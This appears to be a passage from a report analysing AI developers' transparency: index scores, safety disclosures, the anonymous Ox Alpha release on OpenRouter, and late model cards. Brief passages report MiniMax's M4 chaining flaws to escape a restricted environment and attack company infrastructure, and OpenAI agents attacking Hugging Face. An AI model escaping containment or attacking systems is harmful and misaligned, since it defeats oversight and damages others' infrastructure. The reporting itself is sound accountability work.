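| How the developer acquired its data | 31% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 17% | 0% |
| Risks | 32% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Basic information about the model | 38% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Release and updates | 69% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 63% | 50% |

OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar totals, 35 and 32, but for nearly opposite reasons. DeepSeek gave a fairly good account of how it built R1 but published little about risks and nothing about monitoring after release. OpenAI did the reverse with o3, as it had with GPT-4. A bank that cares about safeguards would learn more from OpenAI's documents, and a researcher who wants to know how the model works would learn more from DeepSeek's, so the totals are not much use to either.

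Training data was the most opaque topic in 2025, as it had been in both earlier editions. Eight companies earned no points for disclosing the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press had widely reported such licensing deals. Wan and colleagues attribute some of this opacity to copyright lawsuits. Companies disclosed nearly as little about computing power, and those whose models probably used the most of it disclosed the least.

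Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their flagship models cost. IBM reported $10 million for Granite 3 8B, including $4 million for data processing, and Writer reported $7–8 million. Neither company is competing to build the largest models, so these figures reveal little about what the leading companies spend.

Companies were much more willing to publish flattering test results. Twelve of the 13 reported how capable their model was, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

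Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies help sell their products by publishing capabilities but expose themselves to lawsuits if they disclose risks.

Two results are relevant to problems with testing a system only through queries. All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. Only seven disclose whether their flagship model derives from another, and which one, so users may know who developed a product without knowing what model it was built from.

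The scores also provide limited evidence on whether security justifies secrecy. Eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe its protections in the detail they ask for with little or no loss of security, and Anthropic and Google seem to agree.

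### Whether companies have become more secretive

The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed. The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because the team changed how it gathered information between the first and second editions, and changed both the questions and the companies between the second and third.

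In 2023 the team scored only the information it could find in public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which it published, and the companies used them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Most of that year's improvement therefore came from companies' answers to the index. The public gained the information, but the rise is poor evidence that companies had begun to document their models better without being asked.

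For 2025 the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. Several of the altered indicators, including the one on capabilities, became stricter. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 were missing, and four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index. The new companies averaged 21.5. Without them the mean would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

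Of the nine companies with scores in both years, IBM and Writer improved. The other seven fell, in most cases by less than ten points, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of Mistral's drop, although Anthropic lost only five points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

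Some companies clearly disclose less than they used to, and stricter questions cannot fully explain the change. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and fewer companies than before described the stages of training and their objectives. Measuring the size of the decline would require comparing the nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators, which is little data for inferring a trend.

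The scores are also becoming outdated, because they apply to the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and the team finished scoring before several disclosure laws took effect. The index also does little to penalise late disclosure. Two indicators require test results by the time of release, but a company can satisfy most of the others months later. Google, for example, lost few points for publishing its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

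### Who discloses more

Business customers seem to make the biggest difference to disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it asks about training data and safeguards before it buys. Consumers rarely ask about either. This fits the economic theory that sellers disclose voluntarily when buyers notice and penalise non-disclosure. But the evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just four companies that sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

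Open weights are a poor guide to how much a company discloses. The five companies that let anyone download their flagship model's weights scored higher on average than the eight that did not, but without IBM the gap shrinks to a few points. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their weights and scored 32 and 26, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. Someone who downloads a model can run it offline, retrain it and be sure that it will not change, but cannot tell from the weights which books it was trained on or which dangers its developer tested for. IBM was the only company that also released code for training and running its model.

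Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They guess that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

AI21 Labs and Writer are start-ups, yet they disclose more than Google and Meta, so a shortage of staff can hardly explain the larger companies' secrecy. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, including the data, computing power and cost, which shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business. The same disclosures could do more harm to OpenAI, because a developer at the frontier has more to lose from helping its rivals.

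### Safety results for Chinese models

An index of flagship models leaves out most of what companies release. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, instead reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) presents the findings, summarising a Reuters report.

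SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6% of the total. For nine of these, about 1% of the total, the result was available at or before launch, and for the other 22 it came after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure, but no result for the specific model.

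The share depends heavily on which releases are counted. Developers often release a model in several sizes and variants, and if SemiAnalysis counted each separately, the 857 releases represent far fewer decisions about whether to publish safety tests. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers published such tests for language models. A figure for the past year, or for each company's main models, would better reflect current practice.

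The count also doesn't show that Chinese companies are unusually secretive, because it has no American comparison. In the transparency index, which allows a rough comparison, neither of the two Chinese companies published risk tests when it released its flagship model, but seven of the 11 other companies didn't either. A count that included every minor release by American companies would probably also find a lower rate of disclosure than a count of their flagships alone.

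Some of the 813 releases without a disclosure may have been tested. *Abandoned?*, a ChinAI newsletter article on Chinese safety benchmarks, points out that developers can sometimes run these tests themselves without involving the organisation that created them. A private test may well have led a company to fix a fault before launch, but it does not help a deployer choose between two models.

Disclosure practices may be changing too quickly for a count that ends in September to capture. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times in December 2026, Ma (2026) reported that MiniMax had described alarming abilities in its new M4 model, including chaining software flaws to break out of a restricted environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax said it had withheld some of M4's capabilities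 from the public version. This is a company's account of its own product, but it reveals more than a safety score alone would have.

### Model cards and AI agents

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found model cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, out of about 944,000 models there. Of the 926 cards in English, 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code. The researchers set that minimum because they wanted detailed cards for an experiment.

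A shorter card is not necessarily a bad one, since the original proposal was for a record of one or two pages, which might well come to fewer than 1,000 words. But the result depends heavily on the definition, as the gap between 993 and 231 shows. Documentation is almost universal among popular models by the looser standard, while about three quarters of the English cards fail the stricter one. Popular models probably have better cards than the hundreds of thousands of models that few people download.

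Toma and colleagues also showed that a language model can write a model card from files the developer has already posted, such as a research paper. In a test on 48 models, just over half of the generated cards were fully correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated text differed most from the developers' own in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

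Generating model cards automatically could save small developers a lot of tedious work and make existing information easier to find. It also makes the existence of a card a worse measure of disclosure. If every model gets an automatic card, the share of models with cards will reach 100% even if no developer reveals anything new, and the sections that hospitals and schools depend on most will be the least reliable.

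The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 leading AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or operating other software. It drew on public information and correspondence with the agents' developers. Only four of the agents had their own system card, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Some of the other 26 agents may run on models with excellent documentation. Someone counting models would class any such agent as documented, even though its customers lack information about what the agent's developer added, such as permission to send emails or make purchases.

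### Reports and grades

Companies' own accounts of their practices are more favourable. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, analysed voluntary reports that companies and other bodies had submitted under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that reported. The OECD found that many of the reporting organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices.

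A company can test its models thoroughly and still score low on the transparency index if it publishes little that outsiders can check. It also has much more freedom in describing its methods than in answering whether it has disclosed, say, the size of its training data. Microsoft reported under the G7 scheme but declined to take part in the index.

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged quality by grading nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. The institute praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions a provider gives a model before the user's text) and a specification of how its models should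 behave.

Ten of the index's 37 indicators belong to this area. Only some of them concern documents that a user or auditor would need, covering the system prompt, the specification of the model's behaviour, the reporting of serious incidents and openness about extreme risks. Others concern whether a company has signed up to various codes and commitments, how it has engaged with proposed safety laws, and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Opposing a bill could therefore lower a company's score even if it had published every test it had run.

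One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the answers also served as evidence for the grades. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, which could have lowered their grades both through that indicator and by leaving graders with less evidence. All four got a D or D−, but so did Z.ai, which had responded.

The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot trace a B− back to particular facts as they can with a score on the transparency index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several prominent members of the panel share serious concerns about advanced AI. Those views matter more when the panel judges whether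 a safety plan is adequate than when it records whether a company has published one.

The institute reported that DeepSeek had published no safety framework (a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks). That was correct in June, but according to Ma, by early December DeepSeek had released a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for its most advanced models.

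## Cases of models offered without naming their maker or origin

Surveys of what AI companies disclose start from a list of companies, so they can't include a model until its maker is known. Ox Alpha's maker was unknown for six days in August 2026. In that time the model became one of the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies.

### From listing to identification

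On August 14, the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3. On August 20, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. OpenCode promised a week of nearly unlimited use and said that the provider, which it did not name, had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day.

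OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page described the model as suited to coding, long tasks by agents and "production workloads". OpenRouter said that a third party had developed and was operating the model and had chosen to remain anonymous. It did not name the third party or say where the servers were, how long the provider would keep users' prompts, which earlier model or data Ox Alpha came from, or whether anyone had tested it for safety. The page also ranked the public apps that sent the model the most traffic. The top three, which included Anthropic's Claude Code, had each sent it more than 1.5 billion tokens.

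Developers spent the weekend of August 22–23 trying to work out who had made the AI coding model Ox Alpha. That Sunday, *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reported that no company had admitted to making it. OpenRouter had emailed users that free access would end on Monday, but people were still using the model on Wednesday. In the seven days to Tuesday, it processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, twice as many as the next most used model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

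On Wednesday, August 26, Z.ai identified Ox Alpha as its own model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The free listing stopped working, and Z.ai had released the weights by the next day, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The company's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model's design and lists its size as 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. People who had spent the week building on Ox Alpha could now look up these details.

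OpenRouter later added a notice to the top of its page, *Ox Alpha* (2026), naming Z.ai as the model's maker. It left the old description underneath, including the statement that the provider "has chosen to remain anonymous".

### Who kept the prompts

OpenRouter stated on the model's page that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. Riley noted that OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous models were broader and covered training, evaluation and improvement. OpenCode advertised that its provider kept nothing.

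Both platforms' statements may have been true, since a provider can treat requests differently depending on how they arrive. But users could not check either one. If the provider had been named, they could at least have compared the platform's promise with the provider's privacy policy. A developer who switched from OpenCode to OpenRouter to keep using the same free model would have gone from no retention to retention for an unstated period.

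The US Commerce Department had added Zhipu AI to its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it and other companies of advancing China's military modernisation. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules. An engineer who pasted an employer's unpublished designs into the coding assistant could therefore have been exporting them to a listed company, with no way to know it. The list doesn't forbid Americans to use the company's products, and most of what people type into a coding assistant is probably harmless.

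Before European companies give personal data to a supplier, the law requires them to sign a contract with it and check where the data will end up. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* points out that they can do neither if the supplier is anonymous. This might not have affected a programmer working on a game engine, but many companies' code comes with personal data, for instance in error logs or in test files copied from customer records.

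Once Z.ai had come forward, a company could decide whether it was willing to deal with it. By then, Z.ai already had the prompts.

### The first benchmark result

Part of the excitement about Ox Alpha came from a test by Ben Davis, a developer, in which it scored above 80% on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 65% on the same tasks and GPT-5.6-sol scored 52%. Davis warned that results from so few tasks can vary widely.

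We can estimate that variance by treating the result as eight successes in ten. If the model's true success rate on tasks like these is p, the share it solves in a random sample of ten varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/10). By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with any p within 1.96 standard errors of 0.8. The lowest such p is about 0.49, where the standard error is about 0.158 and 1.96 times that is about 0.31, just enough to reach 0.8. The highest is about 0.94. Both rivals' scores fall within this range.

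Comparing models on identical tasks is somewhat more informative than this, because no model gets an easier set. But if Ox Alpha and GPT-5.6-sol were equally good and got different results on three tasks, Ox Alpha would be the one to solve all three one time in eight. Scores of 65% and 52% can't come from single attempts at ten tasks marked pass or fail, so Davis probably averaged several attempts or gave partial credit. Repeated attempts would give a more exact score on those ten tasks, but wouldn't make them more representative of the rest.

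Davis, who had published the first score, corrected it within a few days by running the full benchmark. According to Riley, Ox Alpha scored roughly level with "GPT-5.6-sol mid" (presumably that model on a medium setting), rather than well ahead of it. A model card with full results would have given testers a figure to compare with theirs from the start, though it would have been the maker's own figure.

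### Guessing the maker

A developer known as unclecode had built a tool called modelprint, which sends nine technical probes to an anonymous endpoint and compares the responses with those of known models. The anonymous model Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine. Four of those six concerned the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four.

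*What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists other clues pointing to Z.ai: the way Ox Alpha encoded video, answers nearly identical to those of Z.ai's models, and a pattern of testing unreleased models under "Alpha" names. On the Kingbench test, Ox Alpha scored 87.5% and GLM-5.3 scored 91.25%.

The researcher Robert Lukoszko also analysed the tokenizer but concluded that it matched Microsoft's Phi and MAI models. The technology site tbreak reported that this analysis ruled out OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. Another analysis suggested that the tokenizer was cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer that would have been an odd choice for a Chinese company. Some people suspected that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had made the model. By the weekend, the analyst Andrew Curran found people "less sure of anything" than the night before.

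The modelprint result turned out to be right about the company but wrong about the model, because GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3 are different models. The tool's documentation already included a warning about this: "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." When two models split text in the same way, the most likely explanation is that one company made both, but a company can also adopt a tokenizer that someone else has published or build on another company's weights.

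A tokenizer match also cannot establish who operates the servers. The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash are now public, so anyone with the hardware can run it, and every copy will split text in the same way. Even extensive probing of the model is unlikely to identify the operator.

Z.ai had done the same thing in February with Pony Alpha, an early version of GLM-5. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, the blogger davedean (2026) compared the model's token counts for 17 strings with those of four published tokenizers. GLM-4's tokenizer matched Pony Alpha on 16 of the 17, but all four tokenizers matched on six of the strings, so those six did not help identify the model. On the other 11, GLM-4's tokenizer matched ten and the runner-up, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, matched five. The best single clue was a control marker from the GLM models, which took two tokens on Pony Alpha and GLM-4's tokenizer but six or eight on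 the others.

The mismatch was a string of emoji, which davedean took as support for the idea that Pony Alpha was a newer model and not just GLM-4 with more training. That was a reasonable guess, but a perfect match would presumably have counted as evidence for Z.ai too. Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own five days after the launch, according to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*.

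Hunter Alpha, the main subject of the same article, appeared on OpenRouter on March 11, 2026, and many developers took it for DeepSeek's next model. Its advertised size and capacity fitted rumours about that model. Both Hunter Alpha and DeepSeek's own chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of their training data. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the strongest signal was its style of reasoning, which is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, thought it was probably not DeepSeek's, because it handled tokens differently.

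Ozkul was right. Hunter Alpha was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. But the wrong guess has persisted. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, written five months later, still treats Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4.

Platforms can make a model's maker harder to identify. In 2025, OpenAI offered OpenRouter a two-week trial of unreleased models, which ran under the names Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. OpenRouter had about 24 hours to remove clues to the maker, according to *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a blog post by the coding-tool company Roo Code. Staff disguised the format of error messages and changed the identifiers attached to answers. As OpenRouter had expected, some users still recognised the maker from the tokens and the way the model called other software.

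Customers can ask only the platform about an anonymous model, but the platform has agreed to help keep the provider's identity secret. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since it could lose the next trial if the name leaked.

### The licence for anonymous models

Anyone who uses one of these models accepts OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026). The current text dates from September 14, 2026, almost three weeks after Ox Alpha's preview ended. Riley's description of the August terms suggests they covered similar uses of people's data, but the other clauses may not have applied to Ox Alpha's users in their current form.

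The first clause lets OpenRouter withhold a provider's name and origin from users if the provider asks. The agreement describes the models as developed by the provider or licensed to it, so the anonymous provider may not have made the model.

Under the same clause, OpenRouter may collect what users send and share it with the provider. If the model's listing mentions training, the provider will log everything in full and keep it. Ox Alpha's provider kept prompts even though the listing ruled out training. The agreement sets no limit on how long a provider may keep prompts. According to Hunter Alpha's listing, the provider logged everything and might use it to improve the model. Two later previews were Space Bunny Alpha from MiniMax and Union Alpha from a company called Unbiased. According to their listings, the provider might keep prompts but would not train on them.

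Users must also promise that they have all the permissions needed to share the content. This is hard to promise honestly about other people's information, because users cannot name the recipient when asking a customer or colleague for permission.

The agreement allows OpenRouter to withdraw a model at any time, with or without notice. It states that access is free "in consideration for the provision of your User Content".

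In return, users grant OpenRouter a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use their content to run and improve its service. If the listing mentions training, OpenRouter may also pass the content to the model's provider, but only to train, evaluate and improve that model. Because the licence is irrevocable, users can't withdraw their consent when they find out who the provider is.

The provider receives a scrambled identifier instead of the user's name, and OpenRouter promises to forbid providers by contract from identifying users. These protections would do little for a company whose name appears throughout its code. Users could hardly enforce the ban, because it is in a contract between OpenRouter and a company they can't identify.

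Under the agreement, users may not submit health or financial information, data about young children, or anything else whose distribution the law restricts. They also may not use a model on behalf of a third party without express permission in the agreement. These precautions are sensible when the operator is unknown, but they fit badly with a listing that recommends a model for production work. A clinic, a bank or an agency writing software for clients could hardly use the model that way without breaking these rules.

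Three of the bans affect outside testing:

- *Reverse engineering.* Users may not reverse engineer a model or otherwise try to get its source code. Counting tokens to guess the maker doesn't reveal any source code, so it may well be allowed, but the agreement doesn't define the term.
- *Bypassing safeguards.* Users may not get around filters, guardrails or content restrictions. This makes sense as a rule against abuse, but the agreement has no exception for researchers, and the usual way to find out whether a safeguard works is to try to get past it.
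- *Publishing performance information.* Users may not publicise "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of the models. A score that a user measured independently is arguably not confidential. The agreement does not settle the matter, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against publishing.

Makers of named models often impose similar rules, but they may also publish their own safety tests or give selected researchers permission to do more. The maker of an anonymous model has published nothing about it under its own name, and researchers don't know whom to ask. Enforcement of these bans matters more than their wording. Developers openly posted scores and fingerprints for Ox Alpha in August, and the bans would do little harm if OpenRouter continued to tolerate such posts.

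### Impersonators

Because Ox Alpha had no official website, other people set up sites under its name. Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) counted 80 new domain names containing "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" between the launch on August 20 and Z.ai's announcement. On August 26, one of these sites was Google's first result for the model. Its chat page passed questions to the real model, and the site invited visitors to "Paste an entire codebase, a 500-page spec, or a week of transcripts."

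Whoever ran such a site could read everything visitors typed. Several of these sites stopped working when the free listing closed, which suggests they had no connection with Z.ai. While the maker was anonymous, visitors could not tell whether a site was connected with it, and Z.ai could not have asked anyone to take the sites down without revealing itself as the maker.

The security company Netcraft sells protection against impersonation, so it has an interest in the problem. It gives no evidence that any of the sites stole code, and some of the 80 domains may have been empty. Models from famous companies attract imitators too. Without a count for a comparable named model, nobody can say how many of the 80 were due to anonymity, but the point about takedowns doesn't depend on the number.

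### What makers and testers gain

The week gave Z.ai a large practical test. Z.ai said that it had never before run a cluster of Chinese-made chips under such heavy traffic, and that the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. It did not say which chips it had used. A company could run this test under its own name, but a failure would be much more embarrassing.

Makers also hope that anonymity will get them opinions unaffected by their reputation. The Next Web is wary of the data terms but calls an anonymous launch a legitimate way to benchmark a model before announcing it. Many of Ox Alpha's testers suspected within days that it came from Z.ai, so the belief that the model was Chinese probably influenced some later reactions. Its very high usage figures are weak evidence of quality because the model was free. As Yicai Global notes, they do not show how many people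 used it or how often it succeeded.

The anonymous release also attracted publicity. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called Ox Alpha "very impressive", and Stripe was buying OpenRouter at the time, according to tbreak. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash, people had been guessing about it for six days.

Users got early, free access to a capable model. For a student or hobbyist working on public code, this had almost no downside, since a provider learns little from prompts about code that anyone can download. Companies with confidential code faced a greater risk. Netcraft advises them to treat an anonymous model like any other software component of unknown origin, and to test it without giving it access to their real code.

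A platform could reduce the risk without naming the maker, for example by stating how long the provider keeps prompts and which tests the model has passed. Those details would not have told users of Ox Alpha that its operator was on the Entity List. A warning that it was would have come close to naming Z.ai, because few companies on the list could have built the model.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

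Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by votes from people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. This anonymity is necessary for a fair comparison, and voters normally learn the models' names afterwards. Developers may also enter unreleased models under code names.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) objected to how a few companies had used this option. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. They argued that a company that can test many variants without disclosing the weaker ones will get an inflated ranking. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

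Chance alone can produce a large advantage. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each one's measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 measured ratings will, on average, be about 20 points too high. If the company published that number, it would gain an advantage in the ranking from the number of variants it tested.

The Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its policy on testing unreleased models was public. It also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so companies can't report the best result from their private tests. This deals well with the problem of chance if the published score rests on new votes, because a lucky variant will then fall back to its true level. It deals less well with the complaint about unequal access, because a company with 27 attempts can still find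 out which style of answer voters like best and release a model that uses it. Whether this is cheating or ordinary product development depends on what readers take the ranking to measure. Readers who see only the final score would interpret it differently if the Arena published the number of private attempts beside it.

### A named product on an unnamed base

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sold the coding model Composer 2 under its own name. It reportedly built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and did not say so at launch.

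Cursor's customers were much better off than Ox Alpha's users. They had a company to complain to and a contract that governed their code, and running a Chinese model's weights on one's own servers does not send anything to China. But they did not know the model's history. A customer who knew that the base model was Kimi K2.5 could have looked up what outsiders had found about it, including any weaknesses that further training might not have removed. A customer whose own rules forbid Chinese models would also have needed to know the model's origin.

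Customers can judge whether tests of the original model still apply only if they know what that model was. Cursor could reply that its own training had changed the model so much that such tests would mislead, which may be true of some of them. Leaving out the base model's name is also common among the companies in the 2025 transparency index. Naming it would have lost Cursor some prestige, and perhaps some sales to customers who avoid Chinese models. It would hardly have helped a rival, since Moonshot had already published the weights.

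## Cases of named models released or changed with late or missing documents

Like Cursor's customers, people who use a large developer's model know which company to ask when its documents are late or missing. Most of these developers had made public promises about documentation, so outsiders can compare those promises with what each company published and when.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public for free on March 25, 2025, and called it its most capable model yet. It advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks but published nothing about safety tests. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. At the summit, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary and not enforced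 by any country. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, to report publicly on those models' abilities and risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the testing.

The most detailed chronology is in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the campaign group PauseAI wrote to make a case against the company. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. On April 9, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

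The model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the launch. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", though PauseAI describes it as essentially the same model. The card was six pages long and did not mention any outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

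In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, which PauseAI published. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested it.

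Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and told TIME and other reporters that the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But by Google's own account, the institute received the model only after its public release on March 25. The institute's findings therefore cannot have influenced the decision to release the model, though they could have led Google to fix or withdraw it.

PauseAI makes two accusations against Google, and the second is much stronger. The first is that Google broke its promise to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did assess them, and the promise sets no date for publishing the results, so PauseAI claims only that Google violated the promise's "spirit". The second accusation concerns outside testers. Google had promised to explain whether governments were involved, but when reporters asked, it took more than four months to answer. This promise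 had no deadline either, but an explanation is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a model if it arrives months after they have started.

Google's use of "experimental" is harder to defend. A developer may reasonably use the word to warn customers that a model might change or disappear, but the label does not reduce the risk to users. Anyone could use the model for free, and dangerous advice is as harmful from an experimental model as from a finished product.

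### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, while Google was still facing criticism over Gemini, and said it would not publish a system card. According to Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so under OpenAI's interpretation it had not broken them.

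This argument has some merit, because some dangers grow with a model's abilities. If testers find that o3 can't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, a weaker model from the same company probably can't either, and repeating an expensive test might add little.

But many of the results in a system card are about behaviour, and a weaker model can easily behave worse. It may be easier to persuade to drop a refusal, or more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A company choosing GPT-4.1 for its price would need those results for GPT-4.1, and could not work them out from the card for o3. OpenAI also decided which of its own models counted as frontier models. Any developer could use the same reasoning to avoid documenting a popular product, as long as it also offered a slightly better one.

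Meta released Llama 4 the same month with publicly downloadable weights and a model card, but no technical report. Nolan describes the card as about as brief as Google's and says it also drew criticism from safety researchers. A technical report would have been a natural place to explain how the released models related to the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues found Meta had tested in Chatbot Arena.

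Because Llama 4's weights are public, outsiders can test it far more thoroughly than Gemini or GPT-4.1, which makes up for some of the missing documentation. But Meta had more reason than Google or OpenAI to publish its own test results early, because it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If an outsider finds a serious danger a month later, Meta can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

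xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August, although it too had signed the Seoul commitments. It was charging subscribers for the model in the meantime, so it would have had more trouble than Google in presenting the launch as an experiment.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 some of these promises had legal force. A Californian law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules, covers four kinds of risk:

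- *Cyber offense.* The model helps people carry out large cyberattacks.
- *CBRN.* The model helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- *Harmful manipulation.* People use the model to distort public opinion or elections, for example.
- *Loss of control.* People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI was not following the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September) a risk tier in any of the four categories. Forlini found the missing loss-of-control assessment striking because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

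The group had accused OpenAI of a similar violation in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), that was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the accusation but conceded that the wording of its rules was ambiguous.

OpenAI told Fortune in September that it was "confident" it was complying with the law. It had rated the new models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

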